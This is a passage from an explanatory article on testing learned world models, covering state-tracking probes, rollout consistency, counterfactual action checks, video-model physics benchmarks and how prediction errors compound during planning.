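These networks were small by today's standards, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since improved the scores, for example by training networks to predict several moves at once, as in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026). The interpretation of low scores has also changed. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) takes pairs of routes that meet at an intersection and moves their shared destination progressively further away. As the distance grew, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the network still represented the correct intersection in 99.8 per cent of cases. The paper attributes the low scores partly to position errors that arise later, on long and unfamiliar rides. A correction aimed at those errors raised compression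 from 0.524 to 0.691. A low score therefore shows that a model treats two equivalent histories differently, but it doesn't show whether the model's map is wrong or only its estimate of its position.

The full test requires the true automaton, which is its biggest drawback for somebody with only recordings. Part of the test works without the automaton. If an engineer knows that two recorded histories ended in the same state, perhaps because both players loaded the same saved game, the model's predictions after each should agree. Agreement is still weak evidence, because a model with the false door rule would apply it after both histories.

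### Teaching the model something new

Somebody who understands the rules of an environment can use them to learn a new fact about it from a few examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test whether networks do this. Their *inductive-bias probe* works as follows:

1. Decide what the state is, according to the rules that the network may have learned.
2. Make many small datasets of histories with labels, where the label depends only on the state. With a finite number of states, each state gets a random label of 0 or 1.
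3. Train a fresh copy of the network a little further on each dataset.
4. Give each copy new histories. Two histories that lead to the same state should get the same label from every copy, and histories that lead to different states should often get different labels.

In one of their environments, which is almost the corridor's token by itself, a token moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. All five types of network always chose a legal move. But on a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored only 0.48 for treating different routes to the same position alike, and the LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78. When the researchers trained an Othello network to output the whole board, the board often had errors but allowed exactly the right next moves. The network had apparently learned only as much about the board as it needed to choose a legal move, which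 was all its training required, and the networks on the line may have done the same.

In the best-known result, researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions in different solar systems. Its predictions of the next position had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, and used PySR to find a formula for its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. For five samples of solar systems, PySR found five different nonsensical laws, including $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. PySR found Newton's law every time when it was given forces from a model trained on the true masses, positions and velocities.

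Part of this failure may come from the data. The network received only positions, and a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the recordings contain little information about that mass, even though the force depends on it. But that wouldn't explain why three of the five laws leave out distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the problem to how the network had been set up, and made three changes:

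- *Continuous coordinates.* The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began with a random code for each, so it had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. The best straight-line fit from its codes to the true coordinates had an $R^2$ of 0.86. Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.
- *Noise in training.* With continuous coordinates, small errors build up in a rollout until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding noise to the past positions during training made the network much better at recovering from its own errors.
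- *A short memory.* They let the network see only the last two positions, where it had previously seen up to 100.

The last change made the difference between two kinds of model. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's law says approximately that

$$\vec r_{t+1} - 2\vec r_t + \vec r_{t-1} \approx -\Delta t^2\, \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\|\vec r_t\|^3}$$

where $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun, $M$ is the sun's mass and $G$ is the gravitational constant. The right side is the acceleration due to gravity, multiplied by $\Delta t^2$. A network that sees only two positions has to compute something like it to predict the third. One that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. This is what Liu and colleagues found when they looked for each quantity inside the network. With two positions, they could read off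 the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999, and with 100 positions about 0.9. For the shape of the ellipse, the pattern was reversed.

The ellipse-fitting network also made better long-range predictions, because it was less sensitive to noise. Choosing the model with the lowest prediction error would therefore have meant rejecting the one that represented the force. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

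Their result doesn't fully answer the earlier one. They made the problem easier by using a single planet and a sun of fixed mass, and they showed only that the force was present inside the network. That doesn't establish whether the network would *use* the state when learning something new, which is what Vafa and colleagues had asked. Choosing a short memory also required knowing that two positions are enough. In the corridor, two frames reveal the counter only if the lamp has just flipped, so limiting the model's memory in the same way would make it worse.

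A network can fail the inductive-bias probe because of the extra training, since it may represent the state well but learn the new labels by some easier route. The probe also requires someone to propose a state in advance, so it is better for checking a suspected rule than for discovering one.

### Following the codes through a rollout

Models such as Dreamer, TD-MPC2 and LeWM predict internal codes, so one can compare a predicted code with the code that the encoder later gives the real observation. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, build a definition of success on this comparison. They call a model *faithful* if, once it has seen enough history, it meets two conditions:

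$$\hat f(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad z = z' \;\Rightarrow\; s = s'$$

Here $\hat f$ is the learned dynamics, $z$ is a code, $a$ is an action and $s$ is the true state. The left condition requires that predicting the next code gives the same result as encoding what happens one step later. The right condition requires that different states never share a code.

To measure the first, they start a rollout from a real observation, feed in the recorded actions, and compare the predicted code $\hat z_H$ after $H$ steps with the encoder's code $z_H$:

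$$\text{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat z_H)$$

This *latent rollout consistency* is 100 per cent for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average code. Collapsed codes could also score well, so a separate network is trained to read the true positions and velocities from the codes.

The three model families were tested in three simple simulations. Pendulum requires swinging a pole upright, CartPole requires doing so by moving a cart underneath it, and Reacher requires moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target. Each model learned either from the true state or from images.

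Reward was often a poor guide to consistency. Dreamer and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards from images although their rollouts were inaccurate within a few steps. On CartPole from images, LeWM had a 10-step consistency of 97 per cent but earned only 151 points, because swinging the pole up takes much longer than 10 steps. To see whether this held more widely, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider examined a large TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks. Across tasks, the rank correlation between reward and 30-step consistency was −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In most of the tasks with a walking body, the model earned almost the maximum reward although its consistency was near zero.

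They then tested which parts of TD-MPC2 were responsible for its reward. TD-MPC2 normally plans three steps ahead and uses a learned estimate of the reward that will follow. They removed the parts that predict rewards, estimate returns and suggest actions, and planned with the dynamics alone, scoring each predicted state by its distance from the goal. Without the estimate of later reward, the two swing-up tasks, Pendulum and CartPole, required plans of at least 20 to 50 steps. Models trained on the true state still earned about 900 points out of 1,000. Those trained on images earned only about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole, which showed that the learned estimate had been compensating for bad dynamics. In Reacher, planning a single step ahead was enough to earn about 950 points, so errors further ahead hardly mattered.

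Velocity was part of the problem, since a single image doesn't show it. Giving TD-MPC2 the true velocities on CartPole raised its 10-step consistency from 30 to 81 per cent, but its consistency at 30 steps was still only 16 per cent. The form of the input also mattered. LeWM could still solve the task when given the true state passed through one layer of scrambling, but not two, even though the scrambling lost no information.

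The same group's remedy is *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026), a model trained without rewards on recordings of random actions. It differs from LeWM in two main ways. The network predicts how fast the code is changing, so each step adds a small change to the current code, and training compares whole rollouts of 10 to 40 steps with what happened. In the table, "right future identified" is the share of cases in which the predicted code was closer to the true future than to any of 512 alternatives, a measure on which collapsed codes can't score well.

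| Model, trained on images | Consistency after 1 second | Right future identified | Pendulum reward | Reacher reward | CartPole reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52% | 53% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 16% | 12% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 0% | 2% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec (best version) | 98% | 71% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

Longer training rollouts greatly improved consistency. In one version on CartPole, going from 1 step to 20 raised it from 0 to 86 per cent. But CartPole from images remains unsolved, and it shows that a model can predict its own codes well even when they leave out much of what matters. The final model of that version reached 89 per cent consistency, but a separate network could recover only about 39 per cent of the variation in the true state from its codes.

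A low score can also mislead. When a check paired the true dynamics with a deliberately noisy encoder, consistency collapsed while reward could stay high, so a low score may come from how a model encodes observations rather than from wrong rules. The simulations are also deterministic, and if chance were involved, even a perfect model would score below 100 per cent.

Latent rollout consistency also covers only the actions in the test recordings. A planner needs to know what changes if it does something else. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, measure this by changing one action slightly and comparing the predicted change in the outcome, $\hat\Delta$, with the true change, $\Delta$:

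$$\text{error} = \frac{\|\hat\Delta - \Delta\|}{\|\Delta\|}$$

One experiment trained two copies of the dynamics part of TD-MPC2, one on successful demonstrations and the other on demonstrations with random noise added to the actions. Both copies predicted the state about equally well, but the copy trained with noise was more accurate about the effect of changing an action, by about 16 per cent when the task was pushing a cube and about 48 per cent when it was inserting a peg. The mathematics of coverage predicts this difference when demonstrators rarely vary their actions.

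Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, changed the state instead. Their TD-MPC2 model of a pendulum beat a program that looks up the most similar recorded case, scoring 0.58 against 0.28 over 10 steps, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no movement. But when they altered the model's internal code to represent a different state, the error in the predicted response was 1.61 times the size of the true response, compared with 1 for predicting no response at all. This was a severe test, because the new states were outside the training data and the method assumed a simple relation between codes and states. Both methods also require resetting the environment to the same starting point, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible on a real street.

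### Building a world with known rules

When a model fails in a complicated game, it can be hard to work out which rule it got wrong. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) isolates the rules in ten simulated physics tasks, each focused on one kind of motion, such as free fall, a bouncing ball, a rolling cylinder or a spinning top. The models receive the complete state, and the tasks involve no reward or chance, so missing information can't explain an error. The designers can also adjust quantities such as the starting speed. One could therefore train a model on slow falls, where a body seems to have no drag, and test it on fast ones to see whether it missed the drag.

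Li and colleagues trained four kinds of model on the same random recordings, gave each 10 real steps, and had it predict the next 90. MoSim, which learns an equation for how fast the state changes, predicted most of the physics tasks far more accurately than the others. For a ball moving in a circle, its mean squared error was 0.0012, compared with 0.018 for a diffusion model, 0.82 for Dreamer's recurrent network and 0.98 for a transformer. In the Atari game Pong, where things change abruptly, MoSim was the worst of the four and the diffusion model was the best. The researchers gave MoSim some help by specifying which inputs were positions and which were velocities.

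Rollout length again affected the results. MoSim's small errors grew exponentially in longer rollouts. For the spinning top, errors fell over time, probably because the top eventually comes to rest and "no change" becomes the right prediction.

A good result in such a test bed is evidence about a type of model and a way of training it, but not about the particular model an engineer has trained on street video, which may have failed for lack of data. The most useful test bed therefore imitates the real recordings, including their gaps. An engineer can write a small simulator with known rules, record it with the same missing actions and cautious players, and see which rules the whole procedure recovers. If the procedure misses the simulator's door rule, the engineer has little reason to trust it with the real one. *AutumnBench* uses a similar approach to test agents that explore, since its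 designers know the rules of every world and can change them.

### Choosing a test, and deciding what can be wrong

| What the engineer wants to know | Suitable test | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Did the world model make the agent succeed? | Replace the predictor with an untrained one, or plan with the dynamics alone | The trained agent and a measurable goal |
| Does the model track the state of a game or a software system? | Compression and distinction | The true automaton, or histories known to end in the same state |
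| Will the model help with new tasks? | Inductive-bias probe | A proposed state, and further training |
| How far ahead are rollouts reliable? | Latent rollout consistency, with a check that the codes contain the state | New recordings with actions, and some measurements of the true state |
| Can a planner compare actions that nobody took? | Change an action and measure the difference | A simulator, or a system that can be reset |
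| Which type of model should I train? | A test bed with known rules | A simulator that resembles the real environment |

A model that fails some of these tests may still be good enough for a particular task. Faithfulness, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider define it, requires a code to contain the whole state, so that the model can be used for any task. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue for a less demanding standard, because a model has limited capacity and any capacity used on details that never affect a decision is wasted.

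The standard rests on a calculation that many planning methods repeat, the *Bellman update*. Let $v(s)$ be an estimate of how much reward will follow from state $s$. For a policy $\pi$, the update improves the estimate by looking one step ahead:

$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s')\Big]$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions $v$, if it produces the same updates for all of them. Grimm and colleagues argue that this principle underlies the success of MuZero and several similar systems. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops the idea further and points out that ordinary model learning takes no account of what the model is for.

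If only reaching cell 5 earns a reward, a corridor model that tracks only the token is value equivalent for policies and value estimates that depend only on the token's position. The model would fail a test of state distinctions, but this would not make any decision worse. TD-MPC2's poor consistency may be partly harmless for the same reason, as long as its dynamics and its estimate of later reward are used together and the task doesn't change.

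Whether a false rule is value equivalent to the true one depends on which policies are considered. If the reward is for opening the door, the false rule that any push in cell 4 opens it gives exactly the right updates for every policy that pushes only when the lamp is on. The players on film follow such a policy. But a planner searching for a faster way through the door will also evaluate policies that push when the lamp is off, and for those the false rule is not value equivalent. An engineer who accepts a partly wrong model because it is value equivalent therefore has to know which policies the planner might choose, and stop it from choosing any others.

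## Where models trained on video get the rules wrong

A failed test shows that a model has some rule wrong, but fixing the model usually requires knowing why. Researchers have closely studied four kinds of error in models trained on video. Some models continue a scene the way the most similar training scene continued. Others apply a common rule when the evidence favours a rare one, show a robot succeeding at a task it actually failed, or predict nearly the same future whatever action they are given. Training on more video of the same kind reduces some of these errors much more than others.

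### Copying the most similar case

A model that has learned that a ball keeps its speed when nothing touches it can apply the rule at any speed. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether video generators learn laws in this general form. They trained the generators on simulated clips of coloured balls moving at constant speed, colliding without losing energy, or falling after being thrown sideways. The generator receives three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and produces the rest of the clip. Software then measures how fast the balls move in the generated frames.

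For the ball moving at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters had an average velocity error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range. This is almost perfect, since the measuring software alone produces an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. Collisions followed the same pattern, with errors below about 0.03 inside the range and roughly 0.15 to 0.3 outside it.

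Further tests suggested that the models were imitating individual training clips. In one test, the training clips showed only fast balls, and the researchers mirrored the clips so that the balls moved in both directions. When given a slow ball, the model could make it reverse direction after the first few frames, although no ball in training did that. Apparently, the model continued the scene like a clip of a fast ball, sometimes one moving in the opposite direction.

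The most similar training clip depends on which attributes the model compares. When a model trained on red balls and blue squares was given frames of a red square, it turned the square into a ball immediately after those frames, so colour counted for more than shape. Kang and colleagues tested other pairs of attributes and found that colour mattered most, followed by size, velocity and shape.

This kind of matching would give an arbitrary answer about a push with the lamp off. In the corridor film, the door opens after pushes in cell 4 with the lamp on and stays closed after other actions there with the lamp off. A model that gives more weight to the action will predict that the door opens, while one that gives more weight to the lamp will predict that it stays closed and will be right only by luck.

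These generators were small, and the researchers trained them from scratch on simple shapes. A model trained on internet video has far more cases to draw on, so fewer real scenes fall outside its range. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) tests such models with Physics-IQ, a benchmark that covers fluids, optics, solid mechanics, magnetism and heat. INSAIT, the research institute that developed the benchmark with Google DeepMind, reports in *New benchmark Physics-IQ challenges AI video models' understanding of the physical world* that it contains 396 real videos, and that Sora, Runway and VideoPoet produced convincing pictures but did not accurately capture the physics. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

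The survey *World Models* describes the general problem that nothing in these models enforces physical laws. Generated objects usually fall, liquids flow and solid bodies collide because they usually do so in the training videos.

### Falling back on the common rule

Some conditions are much easier to film than others. For example, there is more footage of dry roads than of icy ones, so a model trained on this footage may predict dry-road braking even after its input video has shown a car sliding.

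A model is sometimes right to favour a common rule. Suppose it has trained on film of many corridors, and corridors where the lamp flips every third step outnumber those where it flips every fourth step by 16 to 1. The model then receives a short clip from a new corridor, drawn from the same mix. If the clip covers two steps without a flip, the three-step rule is still about 11 times as likely as the four-step rule, and the model should favour it. A third step without a flip would rule out the three-step rule, and a model that still used it would be ignoring the evidence.

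Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, built a benchmark called TailWorld to detect this. Its scenes contain a disc that can hit a movable pillar, or a ball and a cylinder in the three-dimensional version. The hidden rule is how bouncy the collision is, how heavy one object is compared with the other, or both. The objects look the same under every rule. Each task goes like this:

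1. The model receives a *calibration clip*, up to six seconds long, in which the objects collide under the current rule.
2. It receives half a second of a new scene with the same rule but different starting positions and speeds. Nothing collides in this half-second, so it reveals the motion but not the rule.
3. It predicts the next five seconds.

The simulator runs the new scene twice from the same starting point to produce two *reference futures*, one under the rule in the calibration clip and one under a rule that was common in training. An ordinary error score shows only how far a prediction is from the truth, but comparing the prediction with both futures also shows whether it has moved towards the common rule.

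The benchmark also varies how often the common rules appear in training. Rare rules always make up 5 per cent of the training examples, while common rules make up 5, 20 or 80 per cent, giving common-to-rare ratios of 1:1, 4:1 and 16:1. Other rules account for the rest. The model therefore sees the same number of rare-rule examples each time, so any loss of accuracy on those rules comes from the changed mix.

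The paper's own method, RIFT, represents the rule as a short list of numbers, $z$, that stays fixed throughout a video. Let $m_t$ be how far each object moved in the latest step. RIFT predicts the next movement as

$$\hat m_{t+1} = m_t + b + Az$$

If nothing changes speed, each movement repeats the last one. For each situation, a network supplies $b$, a correction that doesn't depend on the rule, and $A$, which sets how strongly each number in $z$ affects motion. Once the network is trained, each step of the calibration clip gives a simple equation for $z$, and RIFT solves the equations together.

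A short clip may not determine every number in $z$. RIFT therefore keeps a list of reference rules, one for each training environment. For each reference $e$, it looks for a nearby $z$ that fits the calibration clip $C$, and calculates a cost $E_e(C)$ that rises with both the misfit and the distance from the reference. It then selects the reference with the lowest value of

$$E_e(C) - \tau \log n_e$$

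where $n_e$ is the number of times that environment appeared in training and $\tau$ controls how much this counts. At a ratio of 16:1 and $\tau = 1$, the rare rule has to beat the common one by more than $\ln 16 \approx 2.8$ in cost. At $\tau = 0$, any advantage is enough. If the costs are scaled like log-probabilities, $\tau = 1$ amounts to using the training frequencies as prior odds, as in the corridor example. That is reasonable if the model will meet the same mix of rules in use, but not if some rules were rare only because they were hard to film. An engineer can change $\tau$ without retraining anything.

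Xiao and colleagues compared RIFT with two large video models and five earlier methods for adapting to new dynamics. The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and true positions, both over the whole prediction and at its last frame.

| Method | 2D, average | 2D, last frame | 3D, average | 3D, last frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPhyNet | 0.190 | 0.398 | 0.202 | 0.417 |
| GEPS | 0.220 | 0.499 | 0.192 | 0.326 |
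| CoDA | 0.261 | 0.524 | 0.193 | 0.391 |
| NCF | 0.299 | 0.555 | 0.177 | 0.392 |
| MaNGO | 0.177 | 0.349 | 0.208 | 0.377 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 0.438 | 0.640 | 0.587 | 0.757 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.469 | 0.633 | 0.686 | 1.170 |
| RIFT | 0.090 | 0.139 | 0.099 | 0.121 |

RIFT's average error was roughly half that of the best alternative, but the table doesn't show how much of the other methods' error came from favouring common rules. The evidence that this bias caused errors is mainly a few example trajectories, in which MaNGO's objects follow the common-rule future more closely after the collision. The two video models weren't trained on these scenes, so their large errors could have many other causes.

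There is better evidence that RIFT uses the clip. When the researchers kept the starting point and swapped in a clip showing a different rule, RIFT's predictions shifted in the correct direction in every valid case. Without a clip, it did worse than the methods it otherwise beat. It also had the lowest average error on real pendulum videos from IRIS and Delfys75, the two collections that were difficult for methods that estimate physical parameters.

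### Showing success where the robot failed

Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so a gripper that closes beside a piece of fruit nearly always lifts it in the next few frames. A model can learn from this that closing leads to lifting without learning that the fingers have to be in the right place.

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a video model gets the rules wrong by giving it the first frame of a real robot recording and the robot's complete list of commands, then comparing the video it generates with the recording. In one example, the real gripper misses the fruit, but the generated video shows it picking the fruit up. In a safety test, such a mistake would hide the failure the engineer was looking for.

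The benchmark has 335 recordings of two kinds of robot and of human hands. The tasks are picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Most recordings last about two minutes and contain many attempts, about 40 per cent of which fail. At the end of each attempt, a vision-language model checks the generated frame against statements about the real one, such as whether the gripper is holding the green cup. A separate score measures how closely the arm and the objects follow their real paths. These are the results for people operating the AgiBot G2 robot, on a scale from 0 to 100:

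| Model | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, whole recording | Path, first 30 seconds | Path, whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |

About 60 per cent of attempts succeed, so a model that showed every attempt succeeding would get an outcome score of around 60. Over the first 30 seconds, only GE-Sim 2.0 scored higher.

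Every model in the study scored higher on the arm's path than on the objects' paths. Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 on the arm and 45.4 on the object, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. This makes sense because the commands largely determine where the arm goes, while the fruit's motion depends on exactly how the fingers touch it. The fruit also covers few pixels, so, like the corridor's lamp, it has little effect on a pixel-based loss.

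The scores count every wrong outcome alike, so they don't measure how often models show a success that didn't happen. Models also sometimes show a failure when the robot succeeded. In one case the robot closed all the drawers, but the model left one open, even though it followed the arm's path closely (a score of 80.8). If a model shows a piece of fruit in the gripper when it is really on the table, it may get the following attempts wrong too, which could explain part of the decline over the whole recording.

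Duan and colleagues tried to prevent false successes by including failed attempts, about 20 per cent of the total, in the training recordings for this robot. Every model adapted to the robot was trained on that mix, so the results don't show how much the failures helped or whether 40 per cent would have been better.

GE-Sim 2.0 may have done best because it receives the commands as a map of where the gripper should appear in the picture. The paper presents this only as a hypothesis, since the models differ in many other ways. GE-Sim 2.0 had also trained earlier on a closely related robot, and on the other robot, YAM, its lead over the next-best model in overall score shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8. Following the arm more accurately doesn't guarantee the right outcome. When a learned policy controlled the AgiBot robot, GE-Sim 2.0 scored 78.7 on paths to IRASim's 51.6, but 57.0 on outcomes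 to IRASim's 62.2. The difference in outcome scores is small enough to be chance.

### Ignoring the action

A model can receive the action as an input and still make no use of it. Nam and colleagues, whose *AnyGoal* benchmark tests unfamiliar combinations of familiar states and actions, show how this can happen when the recordings come from a single expert. Let $T(z, a)$ be the true next state after action $a$ in state $z$, and let $\pi(z)$ be the action that the expert always takes there. Now consider the predictor

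$$\hat T(z, a) = T(z, \pi(z))$$

A model that ignores the action $a$ can still have zero error on the expert's recordings. It predicts what happens when the expert acts, whatever action a planner asks about. If the corridor's players always pushed in cell 4 when the lamp was on and the door was closed, such a model would show the door opening even when the planner asked about stepping left.

The researchers looked for this in a trained model by keeping the state fixed, replacing the recorded action with each of several alternatives, and measuring how much the model's internal codes changed. In LeWM, the small model that plans by comparing codes, the codes changed less in the parts of each environment where the experts' behaviour was most predictable, such as far from the block in Push-T. A small change can be correct, because some actions have no effect, such as walking into a wall. But the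 check needs only the model and the recordings, and a small change in open space would be a clear warning of an error.

LeWM's planning success was 85 per cent on Push-T but only 27 per cent on Avoid-T, where the agent has to keep away from the block. Another model with almost the same design succeeded in 85 per cent of cases on both tasks. Its training also requires it to infer each action from the codes before and after it, so the codes have to retain whatever the agent controls. This added requirement does not help on every task. On Stack-T, where the agent has to turn the block and place it over a target, that model succeeded in 32 per cent of cases and LeWM in 46 per cent.

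Ignored actions probably don't fully explain LeWM's failure on Avoid-T, because planning there still worked when models received the true state instead of images.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) tests changes to the training data, which *AnyGoal* doesn't. Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter version of Dreamer 4 on recordings from 200 simulated tasks. To measure whether the model used the actions, they swapped actions at random between recordings and divided the resulting prediction error by the error with the correct actions. A ratio of 1 means swapping them made no difference, and they counted the model as ignoring the actions if the ratio was below 1.1.

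Hansen and Wang's first remedy was to continue training on the existing recordings while drawing equally from every task. The 20 tasks with the most video had made up 26 per cent of all frames, and the 20 with the least had made up 0.7 per cent. Equal sampling raised the ratio by 0.29 on average, almost entirely through changes to the part of the model that predicts the next code. Giving that part the extra training with the original sampling raised the ratio by only 0.02.

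The researchers also collected 50 new recordings for each of ten unfamiliar tasks, using several methods. In the "model's choice" method, the model predicts the frames that would follow from several possible action sequences, then carries out the sequence whose predicted frames it handles worst. The measure is how much a predicted code changes when the model turns it into a picture and encodes the picture again. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and acting at random scores 0.118.

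| New recordings | Ratio of errors | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Model's choice | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| People playing | 2.42 | 0.362 |

Training on recordings of random actions made the model more sensitive to actions but less useful for planning than adding no new recordings. Random actions vary a lot but rarely reach the situations that determine whether the task succeeds. Expert recordings do reach those situations, and here they worked as well as recordings of people playing. This is consistent with the *AnyGoal* result because the model had already learned from recordings of mixed quality, and the planning test rewards accurate predictions for behavior close to an expert's.

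The ratio also reflects more than whether the model has learned what actions do. It rose even when the new recordings showed an agent doing nothing, probably because the model was adapting to how the new tasks look. The planning scores come from only three attempts per task, so small differences between them mean little.

### More data or different data

More of the same data helps under familiar conditions. In the experiment with the ball at constant speed, increasing the number of clips from 30,000 to 3 million and the model size from 22 million to 310 million parameters cut the velocity error inside the training range from 0.022 to 0.012.

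Outside the range, more data and larger models did little to reduce error. A medium-sized model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million, and an even larger model was no better. *Towards World Simulator* (Meng, 2025), a benchmark of physical common sense for video generators, also concludes that larger models and better prompts are not enough to fix the errors it found.

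Scale appeared to help much more when Kang and colleagues tested new combinations of familiar objects. Their clips showed a red ball with four other types of object from a set of eight, which makes 70 combinations. They kept ten of these for testing. As the training set grew from 600,000 clips to 6 million, the share of generated videos that looked physically impossible fell from 67 to 10 per cent. But every combination contributed 100,000 clips, so the number of combinations in training also grew from 6 to 60. The experiment can't separate the effect of more clips from that of more variety, though variety seems the more likely explanation.

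RIFT's selection rule gives a common rule an advantage over a rare one equal to $\tau$ times the logarithm of the ratio of their counts. Ten times as much video with the same mix of rules therefore leaves the advantage unchanged. The extra video may still help indirectly, because the model sees more examples of the rare rule and can learn its effects more accurately.

As the proofs about coverage established, no amount of film of an expert who always does the same thing can show what other actions would do. A model trained on many environments may still guess their effects correctly from similar environments. Hansen and Wang's model scored 0.276 on the ten unfamiliar tasks before it received any recordings from them, more than twice the score for random actions. This is evidence for broad training, although the model was small and all of its tasks were simulated. *World Models* leaves open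 whether watching video is enough or whether a model also needs to act.

An engineer can get some idea of whether more recordings of the same kind would help a model by training it once on half the recordings and once on all of them. If the error on the difficult cases is nearly the same both times, doubling the recordings again probably won't help much. The money would be better spent filming failed grasps, unusual speeds, or different actions from the same starting point.

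## Planning with rules that are partly wrong

A planner can do well with a partly wrong model if the errors don't affect its choices. But small errors add up over a long rollout, until the predicted situation is very different from the real one. A planner that compares many plans also tends to pick one that the model overrates, so even a rare error can determine which plan it picks.

### How small errors add up

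Suppose that for every state and action, the model's probability for any event at the next step is within $\delta$ of the true one. One can then pair simulated runs with real ones so that each matching pair has at most a $\delta$ chance of diverging at each step, and at least $(1-\delta)^t$ of the pairs still match after $t$ steps. If that chance is 1 per cent, about 39 per cent of the pairs have diverged after 50 steps and 63 per cent after 100.

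The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration, translates this into reward. Let each step earn between 0 and 1, and let the model predict rewards correctly for any given state and action. If a policy really earns $V$ on average over $H$ steps and the model predicts $\hat V$, then

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\delta H(H-1)}{2}$$

The limit grows with the square of the horizon $H$, because a longer rollout has more chances to diverge and more later rewards to get wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this overcounts, since a rollout that has already diverged can't diverge again. Their version is

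$$|V - \hat V| \le H - \frac{1-(1-\delta)^H}{\delta}$$

No smaller limit is possible. If a machine actually earns 1 at every step forever, but the model gives it a 1 per cent chance per step of breaking down for good, the error equals the limit.

| Steps | Rollouts diverged, at 1% per step | Largest error, original lemma | Largest error, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.44 |
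| 50 | 39% | 12.25 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 63% | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 500 | 99% | 1,247.5 | 401 |

In the last row, the original lemma allows an error larger than the 500 points that anyone could earn, so it says nothing.

A planner that picks the best policy according to the model can lose up to twice the error in the table, because the model may overestimate the chosen policy and underestimate the best one. This is less of a problem when only the final state earns a reward. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that the error from simulating the steps then grows at most in proportion to their number. The planner also picks the best candidate whenever it leads the next by more than twice the error.

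These are worst cases. A rollout that has diverged may differ from reality only in a small detail, such as the position of a leaf. But the lemma needs a limit on the error for *every* state and action, while engineers usually measure the average error over recordings. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version that uses this average, but it adds a term for how far the policy departs from the one that produced the data. That departure will often be large when a planner searches for new behavior.

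Giving an agent perfect predictions shows how much its prediction errors hurt its performance. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) tests this with an agent that, as it plans, generates pictures of what its actions will lead to. Replacing the generated pictures with true ones raised its success rate by 29 to 44 percentage points in Pacman, a maze and Push-T, but by only 3 points in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent did much worse in all four with blank or outdated pictures, so its flawed predictions were still far better than none.

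### How a search picks out the errors

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are all worth 0, and the model's estimate of each has an independent error from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The estimates are right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which will be about 3.2. With 10 plans it would be about 1.5, and with a million about 4.9. So the more plans the planner compares, the more it overestimates the one it picks.

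The errors can also make a worthless plan look better than a good one. If we add one plan that is truly worth 2 and that the model values correctly, there is a 21 per cent chance that at least one of 10 worthless plans looks better. With 1,000 worthless plans, it is practically certain.

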